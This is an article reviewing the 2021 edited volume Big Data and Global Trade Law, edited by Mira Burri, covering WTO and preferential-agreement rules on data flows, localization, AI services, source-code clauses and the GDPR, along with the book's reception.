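# Big Data and Global Trade Law (2021), edited by Mira Burri

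## What the book is, how it frames data as a trade problem, and how it was received

*Big Data and Global Trade Law* is a collection of academic essays on how international trade law applies to data that crosses borders. Mira Burri, a trade lawyer at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland, edited it, and Cambridge University Press published it in July 2021. It opens with an introduction by Burri, followed by sixteen chapters by lawyers, economists and political scientists. The book is free to read, and its open-access record lists a grant for that purpose from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research.

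In the introduction to *Big Data and Global Trade Law*, Burri traces the collection to an international conference at Lucerne in November 2018, part of a project on big data and trade governance that the same foundation sponsored. The contributors last checked their web sources on 1 July 2020, unless a note gives another date, and they leave out the Covid-19 pandemic. The book's evidence, including its counts of treaties and national laws, is therefore generally current to mid-2020, a year before publication.

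Part I covers the law and economics of data flows. It opens with Burri's study of more than 340 trade agreements, drawn from a Lucerne dataset called TAPED, and later chapters discuss the spread of treaty clauses on data, the cost of restrictions and the possible role of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Part II covers artificial intelligence, blockchain and the intellectual property questions that big data raises. Part III covers privacy and other user rights. Part IV compares national and regional approaches, from China to Latin America and Canada, and discusses the ownership of data in the European Union. It ends with a short essay in which Susan Ariel Aaronson urges policymakers to treat data as a special case.

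### The trade rules behind the argument

The WTO administers the agreements that have set the basic rules of trade among most countries since 1995. Of these, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) matters most for digital business. Suppose a company with servers in one country rents online storage to a dental clinic in another. How far the clinic's government may obstruct the sale depends on its schedule, a list of the service sectors it has agreed to open to foreign suppliers. The government may keep unlisted sectors closed. For each listed sector, the schedule also specifies which ways of delivery the commitment covers. An online sale, where the supplier stays in its own country, counts as "cross-border supply".

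Cloud storage has no separate entry because many countries based their lists on a 1991 United Nations product classification. The nearest entry is probably data processing. In Part II of the book, *From E-Commerce to Big Data and AI*, the law professor Anupam Chander reports that at least seventy-seven countries made commitments on data processing services. If the clinic's country is among them and entered no reservations, it has two obligations to the storage company. Under market access, it may not cap the number of foreign suppliers or the volume of their business. An outright ban counts as a cap of zero, as the United States found when Antigua challenged its restrictions on Internet gambling. Under national treatment, it may not treat the foreign company worse than a domestic competitor, for instance by taxing it more. In nearly every sector, listed or not, a government also may not favor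 one foreign country's suppliers over another's.

Now the government passes a law that patient records must stay on servers inside the country. The foreign company can no longer sell to the clinic from abroad, and its home government complains at the WTO. The clinic's government can invoke the general exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS, which cover measures necessary to protect public morals or human health, or to enforce otherwise lawful rules, including rules on the privacy of personal data. The necessity test is demanding: WTO judges weigh how much the measure contributes to its aim against how much it restricts trade, and ask whether the government could reasonably have used a milder tool, such as mandatory encryption. The government must also show that it does not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or use privacy as a cover for protecting local firms. Because privacy is a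 defense in such a case, the government that invokes it has the burden of proof.

The storage company's software also raises an intellectual property issue. TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, requires members to meet minimum standards for protecting copyright, patents and trade secrets. The book's chapters on the subject discuss how those standards apply to data and algorithms.

Groups of countries can also go beyond WTO rules by signing preferential trade agreements, which bind only their members. Most of the new rules on data have come from these agreements. In *Data Flow-Related Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements* (2021), the book's second chapter, Manfred Elsig and Sebastian Klotz date the first e-commerce provision to the 2000 agreement between Jordan and the United States, and the first provisions on data flows to the 2007 agreement between South Korea and the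 United States. They conclude that WTO members began moving their rule-making out of the WTO in the early 2000s.

### From the value of data to the reform of trade law

Burri's introduction sets out the collection's common argument, which begins with the economic importance of data. Companies such as Facebook and LinkedIn offer free services to collect it. An early lead in analyzing data has helped a few firms become some of the most valuable in the world, and ordinary manufacturers and logistics companies now depend on moving it between countries. Burri extends the point to states' capacity to handle data, citing a Chinese supercomputer unveiled in 2016 and the rivalry between China and the United States over 5G mobile networks. These examples of machines and networks support the claim about capacity, but they don't show how much power a state gains from the data itself.

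Burri argues that trade law has not kept up. She says the WTO's rules are still those of 1994, written for physical goods and brick-and-mortar businesses, and that change has come only in small steps through bilateral and regional deals. This describes the GATS text fairly but understates how much the old rules cover. As Chander points out in the same volume, the GATS applies to government measures affecting services, whatever technology delivers them. China once argued that its promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered only physical copies. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled that the promise also covered music sold online, whether or not such sales had been feasible when China joined. So the problem is partly that governments may be bound in markets their negotiators never imagined. The 1994 framework does handle classification badly. A search engine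 or a chat application doesn't fit cleanly into any line of the 1991 list of services, so a government may not know what it has promised until someone sues.

Burri treats national data laws as both obstacles to trade and protections for people. She observes that rules on privacy, national security and intellectual property can all be significant trade barriers, and she sees "data protectionism" on the rise, especially since Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. States responded by localizing data to keep it under their jurisdiction and their laws enforceable. "Protectionism" is a loose word for this, because a government that keeps data at home for fear of foreign spying may have no local industry to protect, and trade law's general exceptions depend on whether a measure is meant to burden trade or only has that effect. Burri also acknowledges that big data and AI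 have increased the risks to privacy, which is only one of several public interests at stake. She concludes that trade law needs workable ways to manage the trade-offs between economic and non-economic aims.

A government bound by the GATS can face a complaint about its privacy law whether or not it thinks trade judges should hear such cases. Trade law therefore needs some account of privacy, and to that extent Burri's argument holds. But her premises do not by themselves show that trade negotiators should design the rules for data. Governments could write those rules elsewhere, as the members of the Council of Europe did with their data protection treaty, Convention 108, and trade agreements could then defer to them. The introduction moves between these two positions without clearly separating them.

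Trade forums still have advantages. Governments can make binding promises there and exchange a concession on data for one on farm goods, and a country that breaks its promises may face retaliation. The threat of retaliation had already weakened by the time the book went to press, because the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

The objections concern both the content of trade rules and who writes them. Because privacy is treated as an exception, the regulator, rather than the exporter, has to justify itself. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* makes this point about a trade agreement that copies its security exception from older WTO texts. It calls this exception extremely limited, covering only nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime policy. That is somewhat overstated, because the GATS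 clause also mentions other emergencies in international relations. The complaint about financial regulation is harder to answer. The agreement lets governments depart from its obligations for prudential reasons, but not to avoid those obligations, so the exception may protect very little.

Burri had already questioned who should write the rules in *The Regulation of Data Flows Through Trade Agreements* (2017), where she warned of the "many negative sides" of power-driven norm-setting in a field as fluid as the digital one. The book's introduction notes a general skepticism about trade forums and cites a companion article, *The Governance of Data and Data Flows in Trade Agreements* (2017), which looks for better regulatory models. In *Designing International Economic Data Law* (2021), Streinz goes further. He argues that governments present their talks as a modernization of trade rules when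 they are arguably designing a new body of law on data that differs in kind from conventional trade and investment law. The United States, the European Union and China have each followed their own strategy. If he is right, experience with tariffs and quotas gives trade ministries no special claim to write these rules.

Burri's answer is for trade bodies to let more parties take part, within a transparent framework possibly modeled on Internet governance. Burri argues in the introduction that governance in general has become less centered on the state, and that opening up trade bodies could make up for some of their shortcomings in democratic participation and accountability. Burri finds the WTO unresponsive so far and has more hope for preferential agreements, citing the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. Burri claims only that this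 agreement "at least partially suggests" that such venues can work. It is an easy test, however, because the three signatories are small, open economies with similar interests. Wider participation also helps those who can afford to attend, and large technology companies can afford it more easily than patients' groups or consumer associations. It also wouldn't change the legal structure, in which privacy protections have to be justified as exceptions.

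The WTO's *International cooperation to make trade and AI work for all* (2025) has since called for stronger cooperation on trade and AI, both at the WTO and with other international organizations. The WTO can be expected to favor its own involvement, but by including other organizations it concedes that trade bodies cannot do the work alone.

Among the contributors, Emmanuelle Ganne (2021) has perhaps the most confidence in the WTO, arguing in *Blockchain's Practical and Legal Implications for Global Trade and Global Trade Law* that it is uniquely placed to promote the legal framework blockchain needs. A blockchain is a shared digital record that many parties can check and no single one can easily alter. Ganne argues that it could replace much of the paperwork in shipping and help customs officers apply WTO rules, for example by exposing counterfeit goods at the border.

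Ganne's leading commercial example was TradeLens, a platform built by the shipping company Maersk and IBM. She describes it as fully operational and, by its own account, processing ten million events a week. Maersk (2022) announced on 29 November that the two companies would close it, and Gronholt-Pedersen (2022) reported that it would be phased out by the end of March 2023. The closure bears out Ganne's warning that such platforms were at most two or three years old and might never become viable businesses. It fits her diagnosis less well, because she looks mainly to law for the missing conditions, whereas Maersk said that the technology worked but the industry had failed to collaborate on the scale required. Clearer rules on electronic documents would not by themselves have persuaded competing carriers to join a platform that Maersk had helped to build.

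### Endorsements, reviews and citations

The warmest published judgments of the book are three endorsements that Cambridge, its publisher, prints on its own page under the heading "Reviews". Thomas Cottier of the World Trade Institute in Bern calls it essential reading. Bryan Mercurio of the Chinese University of Hong Kong calls it the leading collection on its subject and praises the contributors for questioning the status quo. Gregory Shaffer, then at the University of California, Irvine, is more restrained, commending it for bringing together leaders in the field to ask how trade law might be reimagined. All three know the subject well, but publishers choose the praise they print, and Cottier had co-edited an earlier Cambridge book with Burri, *Trade Governance in the Digital Age* (2012).

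The University of Lucerne's *The relevance of global trade law for global data* announces the book and says that Burri was to receive a recognition award from the government of Lucerne. The award honors Burri's research on digital transformation and trade law as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how this volume was received.

No academic journal seems to have reviewed the collection, and searches in English, German, Spanish and Italian found no independent review. Two related books have been reviewed. *World Trade Review* published a 2024 review of *International Trade Law and Global Data Governance* by Neha Mishra, who also co-wrote a chapter of Burri's collection, and Lewis (2025) reviewed Shin-yi Peng's *International Economic Law in the Era of Datafication* for the *Journal of World Investment & Trade*. Each of those books has a single author, whereas Burri's collection has sixteen essays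 with different methods and conclusions, which gives a reviewer less of a thesis to judge. That may explain the lack of reviews better than any judgment of its quality.

Cambridge's page for the book gives an undated count of 17 works that cite it. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists only two, both 2021 articles in *Internet Policy Review*. Kristina Irion, who wrote the book's eleventh chapter, co-wrote both, and Burri co-wrote one, so these two articles aren't evidence that the book reached scholars beyond its own contributors. The true number of citations is probably higher than either count, because RePEc covers few law journals and scholars who use an edited collection usually cite a chapter, which a database may count separately from the volume.

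Burri's opening chapter on data flows has also been cited outside trade law. *Navigating the Data Trading Crossroads* (2024), an interdisciplinary survey of how people buy and sell data, includes it in a reference list that ranges from pricing to privacy law, along with Burri's 2017 article on the governance of data and an article by Mishra on Internet governance. The bibliography of Peng's book lists a different chapter, in which Urs Gasser proposes rethinking how law and technology together protect privacy.

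## Rules on data flows and localization, and what restrictions cost

Recent trade agreements limit governments' control over data with two rules. A data-flow rule requires a government to let companies send information across its border electronically. A localization ban stops it from requiring companies to use or place computing facilities on its territory as a condition of doing business there. A law breaks only the localization ban if it makes a company that stores a dental clinic's patient records keep a copy of each one in the country but lets it send them abroad as well. If the law instead forbids sending the records to one foreign country and lets the company put its servers anywhere else, it breaks only the data-flow rule.

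In practice, the effects of transfer restrictions and localization rules overlap. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not require anyone to store data in Europe, but according to Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, its conditions on transfers abroad led many global technology firms to build large data centers in the Union, often in Ireland, where tax incentives also attracted them. In a small or unprofitable market, Maciel notes, firms may cut their services or leave instead.

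### Old categories and a proposed WTO rule

In the book's opening chapter, *Data Flows and Global Trade Law*, Burri (2021) uses online games to show how badly the WTO's categories fit digital business. It is unclear whether a game sold without a disc or other physical medium is a good or a service. If it is a service, it could be a computer, telecommunications, entertainment or audiovisual service. Almost all WTO members have made extensive commitments on computer services, so under that label a government would have to admit the foreign game and treat it like a local one. Under the audiovisual label, most governments could restrict or discriminate against it. The Appellate Body's ruling on online music doesn't settle which of a government's commitments applies.

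In *WTO Law and Cross-Border Data Flows*, the book's fourth chapter, Mitchell and Mishra (2021) propose that WTO members accept a "horizontal" obligation, one that covers every sector, to allow the data transfers that ordinary business requires. Members would also accept a ban on forced localization. Under these rules, nobody would need to classify the game before deciding whether its maker may move players' data. Governments could still invoke exceptions for acceptable aims, and the text would list privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection and public order as examples.

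Their other argument concerns trust. The GATS lets governments restrict data to protect privacy but doesn't require them to protect it, and a country with weak laws gives its partners a reason to keep data at home. Mitchell and Mishra would therefore require all members to adopt basic laws on personal data, online consumer protection and cybersecurity. Poorer members would get more time and technical help, as they do under the WTO's 2013 agreement on customs procedures. Any permission for developing countries to restrict data to build up local industry would have to rest on evidence and end after a set period.

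They prefer the WTO to smaller agreements because it has more members (164 when they wrote) and because competing treaty templates could split the world into blocs. They admit that the United States, the European Union and China want different things, and that the WTO cannot itself write standards for privacy or security. The lack of agreed standards is perhaps a bigger problem than they acknowledge. If members could satisfy the new obligation with a light privacy law, countries with stricter laws would have little more reason to trust them than they do now.

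The customs moratorium shows that even a narrow consensus can be hard to reach. Since 1998 WTO members have agreed, for limited periods, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as a downloaded film. Mitchell and Mishra report that UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, objects to the moratorium because poorer countries would lose tariff revenue, and that India and African members have supported its position. In March 2024 ministers extended the moratorium until their next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and decided that it would then expire.

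### What the agreements require

Of the 347 preferential trade agreements from 2000 to 2019 that Burri examined, 184 have provisions related to digital trade. Only 28 have a general provision on data flows, which is binding in 12 of them, and only 12 have a provision on data localization, which is binding in 11. Commitments limited to one industry are more common, with 70 agreements covering data flows in financial services and 65 covering them in telecommunications.

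Whether a provision binds depends on its wording. In their 2007 agreement, South Korea and the United States promised only to "endeavor to refrain" from unnecessary barriers to information flows. Burri finds the first binding rule on data flows in the 2014 agreement between Mexico and Panama, and the first on localization in the 2015 agreement between Japan and Mongolia.

The numbers have since risen. *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) updates the Lucerne dataset to November 2023, when it held 432 agreements. Of these, 49 had provisions on data flows and 32 had provisions on localization, and 30 in each group were binding. Maciel reports 477 agreements as of September 2025, 74 with data-flow provisions and 44 with localization rules. The share that deals with data flows has roughly doubled since the book's count, from 8 percent to more than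 15. This comparison is slightly rough because the Lucerne team has since raised its total for 2000 to 2019 to 383 agreements, 30 of them with data-flow provisions. The dataset also includes treaties that never took effect or were later replaced, so it is a better measure of what governments have negotiated than of what now binds them.

The most influential text is the e-commerce chapter of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement negotiated by eleven countries that entered into force in December 2018. American negotiators shaped the chapter before the United States withdrew, and the remaining members kept it unchanged. Each government must allow cross-border transfers of information, including personal information, when they are "for the conduct of the business of a covered person". A separate article bans localization requirements. Neither rule applies to government procurement, and the localization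 ban is looser for financial firms.

Both rules have the same exception. A government may depart from them to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective" if its measure doesn't discriminate arbitrarily, isn't a disguised restriction on trade, and restricts data no more than the objective requires. Unlike the GATS, the CPTPP doesn't list the aims that can excuse a breach. Burri concludes that CPTPP members have more room to regulate but less certainty about what the exception permits.

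The extra room may be smaller than it looks. Maciel reports that governments invoking the WTO's general exceptions often prove that a measure is necessary, but then lose on the conditions about arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions. The CPTPP repeats those conditions. If the clinic's government had joined the agreement and had to defend its law on patient records, privacy would plainly be a legitimate objective. But the defense would probably still fail if the law let domestic insurers send the same records abroad.

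The USMCA, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in July 2020, follows the CPTPP closely. Article 19.11, on data flows, repeats the CPTPP's wording almost exactly, including the clause on exceptions. The localization ban in Article 19.12 has no such clause, so Burri's statement that the USMCA keeps it is right only for data flows. A government that breaches the ban has to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which come from the GATS and cover a fixed list of aims. For financial firms, a separate rule applies the ban only as long as regulators have immediate and complete access to data stored abroad. Mitchell and Mishra approve of this rule because it secures the access regulators need, wherever the server is.

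To investigate where such templates come from, Elsig and Klotz compared 62 e-commerce chapters available in English using WCopyfind, a plagiarism detection program. It matched runs of at least six identical words, ignoring punctuation, numbers and capital letters. Four chapters were dropped because they shared too little text with the others, and the rest formed five clusters. The largest has eighteen agreements signed by the United States or Singapore. Australia and Canada each have a smaller one, the European Union's recent agreements form another, and the last contains the CPTPP, its predecessor and the USMCA. The agreement between Canada and the European Union resembles earlier Canadian treaties more than European ones.

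Shared wording is good evidence that a few governments write the rules and others adopt them, but weaker evidence of what the rules require. The program placed the USMCA's chapter very close to the CPTPP's, even though the USMCA leaves out the exception to the localization ban, and that omission changes what a government may lawfully do.

Elsig and Klotz observed that African countries' agreements did not yet address data flows. That changed in February 2024, when the African Continental Free Trade Area adopted a digital trade protocol with rules on both data transfers and localization. Maciel calls it the largest digital trade agreement by number of participating countries, and more than thirty of the world's least developed countries could eventually ratify it.

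Elsig and Klotz also asked whether governments use these treaties to force change at home. They compared treaty commitments with an index of domestic restrictions on digital trade for 31 countries. Countries with deeper commitments tended to have fewer restrictions, which suggests that many governments promise what they already do, though a simple correlation can't show what the treaties caused.

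### Measuring the cost of restrictions

*The Costs of Data Protectionism* (Ferracane 2021), the book's third chapter, reviews the evidence on what restrictions cost. Much of that evidence depends on an index Ferracane built with two other economists, which rates 64 countries from 0 (completely open) to 1 (virtually closed). Half of the rating comes from restrictions on moving data across borders and half from rules on using data at home.

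The cross-border half of the index first scores each measure by its scope. A measure scores 0.5 if it affects only specific data, such as health records, and 1 if it covers all personal data or a whole industry. That score is then multiplied by a weight for the type of measure. For example, if a country forbids the export of health records, requires financial firms to store all their data locally, and sets conditions on every transfer of personal data, the first measure scores 0.5 for scope and the other two score 1 each.

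| Measure | Scope | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ban on health records | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Local storage for all financial data | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditions on transfers of all personal data | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.75 |

Because cross-border measures make up half of the index, the total of 0.75 becomes 0.375 out of a possible 0.5. The weights rest on expert judgement. If all three types of measure counted equally, the same country would score about 0.42.

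The domestic half of the index includes duties to retain data, burdensome consent requirements, the right to be forgotten and large fines. A high rating can therefore reflect strong privacy protection as well as state control. In 2017 Russia, China and Turkey had the highest overall ratings, followed by France and Germany. Ferracane acknowledges that the index counts only costs and leaves out the benefits of laws that make people more willing to do business online. The researchers also use judgement in selecting measures, since one criterion for including a policy is that they consider it disproportionately burdensome. A large part of a trade tribunal's task would be to decide whether a measure is disproportionate.

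Using this index, Ferracane and colleagues predict that lifting data restrictions would raise firms' total factor productivity by about 4.5 percent on average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that comes from efficiency and technology rather than additional workers or equipment. Another study predicts that lifting cross-border restrictions would increase services imports by 5 percent on average, and by more than 50 percent in Russia and China.

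These figures don't measure the benefits of signing a trade agreement. The productivity estimate assumes that countries also lift their domestic restrictions, which did slightly more harm to productivity than the cross-border ones. Treaty rules on data flows and bans on localization requirements leave most of those domestic laws in place. The import estimate is closer to what a treaty could change, but an increase in imports is not the same as a net benefit to society. Both figures are predictions from statistical relationships, not observations of what happened after a country lifted its restrictions.

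In 2015, a small rented server in Brazil cost 2.4 cents an hour, compared with 1.5 cents at the cheapest secure location elsewhere, according to a security firm's study that Ferracane cites. A law requiring Brazilian data to stay in the country would have made businesses pay 60 percent more for such a server. The gain in jobs from a new data center can be small. Media reports from 2011 found that a billion-dollar Apple data center had created only 50 full-time positions.

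Ferracane finds no empirical evidence that restrictions help a country develop its own technology industry. But Shaffer (2021), in *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy*, attributes the rise of Alibaba and Tencent partly to Chinese control over the data of 1.4 billion people. Shaffer thinks small developing countries have less to gain from such control and probably benefit more from foreign services that rely on open data flows. The two positions are compatible if localization can help domestic industry only in a very large market, but Ferracane's estimates don't test that.

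### How far to bind governments

Shaffer had endorsed Burri's collection, but in this essay, published in a separate volume on AI and economic law, he argues against ambitious trade agreements that free data flows without strong safeguards. He describes eight risks of a data-driven economy, including mass surveillance, damage to democracy and the loss of manufacturing as a route out of poverty. His argument about system failure is the most relevant to treaty design. He says the world economy recovered faster from the 2008 financial crisis because Chinese banks were less tied to the American mortgage market. If China's financial system had been like America's, it might have crashed too. By analogy, a world in which countries regulate data differently may cope better when one approach fails.

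Agreements like the CPTPP already allow for differences through their exceptions, but the burden of proving that an exception applies is especially heavy for a government trying something new. It can hardly prove in advance that an experiment restricts data no more than necessary, because finding that out is one purpose of the experiment.

Shaffer still wants countries to sign a digital trade agreement at the WTO. It would cover electronic contracts and signatures, fraud and spam, and give developing countries extra time and assistance. Regulators would exchange information and review each other's results, while national governments would make most decisions about network security. Mitchell and Mishra want many of the same things. The main difference is that they think governments should also make binding commitments now on data flows and localization.

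There is a good case for making rules on data flows enforceable. Mitchell and Mishra point out that several WTO members write vague data laws even though the GATS requires transparency, which leaves companies unsure what they may do. Peer review does little for a foreign company when the regulator protects its competitor. An enforceable rule would at least let the company's government bring a case. The economic evidence can't yet show how broad that rule should be, because the index combines transfer bans, storage requirements and conditions on transfers in a single score. Ferracane calls for more research on which policies harm trade most.

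The WTO negotiations have so far produced something closer to Shaffer's proposal. They grew out of a statement by 76 members in January 2019, and by November 2023 they had 90 participants, only five of them least developed countries. Burri and colleagues record that on 24 October 2023 the United States withdrew its proposals on data flows, localization and source code because it wanted room to reconsider its own regulation. Shaffer had suggested two years earlier that security concerns were moving the United States toward broader exceptions.

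Maciel reported in April 2026 that the resulting Agreement on Electronic Commerce has no rule on data flows or localization. Its parties must have a legal framework for protecting personal data, but they can choose among several kinds of law. It also encourages them to publish government data in machine-readable formats. The participants left out data flows and localization more because they disagreed than because they shared a belief in caution. The United States still pursues open data flows in bilateral deals. In a joint statement of July 2025, Indonesia committed to provide certainty about transfers of personal data to the United States.

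## Artificial intelligence and privacy under trade rules

Rules on data flows deal with information as it leaves a country. Governments also have to decide how to treat the services that come back, such as loan decisions or readings of medical scans made by computers abroad. Chander (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, the book's fifth chapter, argues that trade law already covers such services but leaves governments room to require "locally responsible" AI, meaning AI that is accountable under the law of the country where its decisions take effect.

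### Foreign AI under the GATS

Volvo discovered that its system for detecting large animals did not recognize kangaroos, because they jump, and began training it on films of kangaroos beside roads. Chander uses the term "AI's Kangaroo Problem" for the risk that a system trained on one population or environment may fail in another. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because companies release products early to be first and spread them across many countries to get more users and therefore more data. No single user sees enough cases to know how often the system is wrong.

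The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Besides Volvo, Chander cites a news outlet's guess that a Tesla that hit a tow truck in Russia had not been trained on Russian roads. Foreign origin is also an imperfect guide to the risk, since a domestic system trained mostly on data from white men may perform badly for many people in its own country. This is a reason to test every system under local conditions, whether foreign or domestic. Chander accepts that stricter obligations for foreign firms would invite a discrimination complaint, and that a size threshold no local company reaches could do the same. Volvo's remedy was to use more local data, but a strict data localization law could prevent foreign developers from doing so for systems that learn from data about people.

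Chander answers two objections to applying trade law to AI at all. The first is that no WTO agreement mentions AI, so governments cannot have agreed to admit it. Chander replies that the GATS covers any measure affecting trade in services, and cites *China – Audiovisual Products*, where China's commitment on sound recordings was held to include online music. He infers that a general commitment on cross-border insurance also covers decisions made by AI. This goes further than the ruling, because music sold online is the same recording in another form, whereas software that replaces a claims adjuster changes who does the work. A tribunal could accept the ruling on music and still ask whether the automated decision is part of the service the government listed.

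The other objection is that trade law concerns the service, not the process behind it. Under trade law, it does not matter whether one employee or a committee made an insurer's decision, so it should not matter whether a computer did. Trade lawyers have long argued over a similar distinction for goods, where an importing country may not be free to reject a product because of how a factory made it. Chander thinks services are different. A patient can rarely judge a diagnosis by inspecting it, so governments license doctors and expect engineers and accountants to follow accepted methods. If governments normally regulate how human professionals work, it is hard to see why AI should be exempt.

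In Chander's first test case, "Dr. AI", a foreign company offers a smartphone app that checks whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The patient's country forbids unlicensed diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing a machine, so the app is not allowed there. Suppose the country has opened data processing to foreign suppliers but not health services. The company would want the app to count as data processing. But under the 1991 United Nations classification, a service belongs under only one heading, and the more specific description prevails. Medical diagnosis is more specific than data processing, so the company would probably lose. A WTO panel on electronic payments in China doubted that anyone could identify the more specific heading so easily. It classified a service with several components by the integrated service they form, which leads to much the same result here.

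If the country has opened health services, its commitment also covers the data processing used to provide them. The government could not admit foreign diagnostic companies and then require them to use domestic AI. It is less clear whether it could keep the licensing ban, because national treatment only forbids treating a foreign service worse than a "like" domestic one, and Chander does not decide whether a machine's diagnosis is like a doctor's.

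The second case concerns a country that bans automated decisions about insurance coverage. Its own insurers use people for this work and foreign competitors are more likely to use AI, so the ban mostly burdens foreign insurers. The country has promised market access and national treatment to foreign insurers that set up offices there. Their home government could argue that the ban amounts to a quota of zero, as the American ban on online gambling did, or that it favors domestic insurers. The quota argument looks weaker because the gambling ban closed off online supply altogether, whereas these insurers could stay in business by hiring human adjusters.

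The government would defend the ban as protecting privacy, public order or public morals, perhaps arguing that it offends human dignity when a machine refuses someone insurance. It would then have to show that the ban is necessary. The complaining government could point to Germany, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires the company to offer human review of a refusal. Under WTO case law, a milder alternative counts against a measure only if it gives the same level of protection. Whether Germany's rule does so depends on the ban's aim. Human review can correct mistakes, but it comes too late if the aim is to stop machines from making the decision at all.

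Chander concludes that the existing rules do not clearly settle whether a government may ban an AI insurer because it is likely to be biased or opaque. He suggests that internationally agreed frameworks for responsible AI might help. An early treaty clause on such frameworks, in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, gives a tribunal little guidance. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) points out that members need only try to adopt ethical AI frameworks, and that the clause refers vaguely to internationally recognized principles.

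### Source code and AI audits

A regulator may need to inspect how a foreign AI system works to check that it obeys local law. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP restricts this by barring governments from demanding a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the program. Article 19.16 of the USMCA extends the ban to algorithms expressed in source code. The agreement defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. Borghi and White, writing on public access to algorithms, note that copyright normally excludes mathematical methods, so the newer clauses can keep secret methods that copyright leaves free for anyone to use.

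Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, compares the clauses in several agreements, three of which show how much they differ.

| Agreement | What the ban protects | What governments may still do |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Source code of mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | Require changes to the code so that it complies with the law |
| USMCA | Source code of software generally, and algorithms expressed in it | Let a regulator or court demand access for a specific investigation or proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure |
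| EU–UK | Source code of software generally | Let courts and competition authorities demand access, as well as regulators protecting users' safety online |

The usual justification for the clause is preventing forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign companies hand over commercial secrets as a condition of entering its market. Irion observes that Japan, the United States and the EU are not accused of this, yet they put the clause in agreements with one another or with similar partners. They regard it as a template for later negotiations with other countries.

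The exceptions mostly help an authority that has already opened a case. Irion mainly objects that AI oversight also needs general rules, such as a requirement that inspectors assess every high-risk system before it goes on sale. The exceptions also give access only to public bodies, not to academics, journalists or independent auditors. Irion's example of a successful code review shows that reading code can be valuable, but it gives this argument less support. American academics found the code behind Volkswagen's emissions cheating as part of an official investigation, which the USMCA would allow.

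Irion (2021) argued, in a study for a German consumer federation, that the clause would also protect the interfaces through which software receives requests and returns answers, because interfaces are written in source code. With access to a lender's interface, an auditor could submit applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. The claim about interfaces seems the less secure part of the argument, because an auditor can use an interface without seeing the code behind it, and a tribunal might well find no breach.

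*International Trade Law and Data Ethics* argues that tribunals could interpret the GATS general exceptions for privacy and public morals broadly enough to cover many ethical concerns about data, including those behind audits of code and algorithms. Preferential agreements usually contain similar exceptions, so a government could invoke them when the source-code clause's own exceptions fall short. But the government would have to prove that its audit was necessary, while experts disagree about how much code reveals of a system's behavior and some prefer software that checks in advance whether an algorithm meets set requirements. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) finds that the exceptions pose several difficulties for the United Kingdom, including how the clauses define the bodies that assess a product's conformity and the need to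 involve private auditors before a system reaches the market.

The clauses may already have influenced legislation. A press report, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, cites internal European Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the report, they show that a digital trade agreement led to tighter limits on access to source code in the EU's planned AI rules. If the report is right, the clause narrowed the rules without anyone needing to bring a complaint.

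The United States withdrew its WTO proposal on source code in 2023, but this did not change the clauses it had already signed. According to TACD, a coalition of European and American consumer groups, the domestic rules the United States wanted to protect include right-to-repair laws. TACD also finds that newer EU agreements give regulators more freedom than the USMCA does.

### The GDPR as a right and as a trade barrier

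The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data so that companies can't escape European protection by moving the data abroad. Data may go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, such as Japan. Transfers elsewhere must meet further conditions. In *The Algorithmic Learning Deficit*, the book's tenth chapter, Yakovleva and van Hoboken (2021) explain that feeding a European's data into an AI system outside the European Economic Area will most likely count as a transfer, whether the company is training the system or using it. So even if a commitment on health services opened a European market to Dr. AI, the GDPR could stop the patient's photograph from reaching the app's servers.

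The EU's rules on transferring personal data abroad expose it to complaints under the GATS. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* suggests that allowing easier transfers to approved countries may breach the duty not to favor one country's suppliers over another's. Limits on processing data abroad may also breach national treatment, because they especially affect foreign companies that lack local facilities. The EU could invoke the privacy exception but would have to pass the necessity test.

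Those who see such rules as trade barriers say they raise costs and prevent AI developers from combining data across countries, which could make AI less accurate. But the economic case allows for some regulation. Global Solutions Initiative (2026) reports an estimate by the OECD and the WTO that global output would rise by 1.77 percent if every economy adopted open data flows with safeguards. It remains disputed whether the GDPR's transfer rules are a reasonable safeguard or an excessive one.

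For the EU, privacy and the protection of personal data are fundamental rights, so it resists treating them as ordinary burdens on trade. In 2018 the Commission wrote this position into model treaty clauses. One lists the restrictions on data flows that governments may not impose. Another lets each government adopt whatever privacy safeguards "it deems appropriate", including rules on data transfers. Unlike the CPTPP's public-policy exception, this second clause has no necessity test. Its wording resembles the GATS exception for national security, which leaves most of the judgment to the government concerned.

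Yakovleva and van Hoboken support strong protection for privacy law but see problems with this clause. A government could escape almost any trade commitment by finding a remote connection to privacy. The clause also gives privacy more protection than other fundamental rights, such as the right to life, and may tempt governments to present unrelated aims as data protection. Trading partners that don't regard privacy as a fundamental right may be reluctant to accept it.

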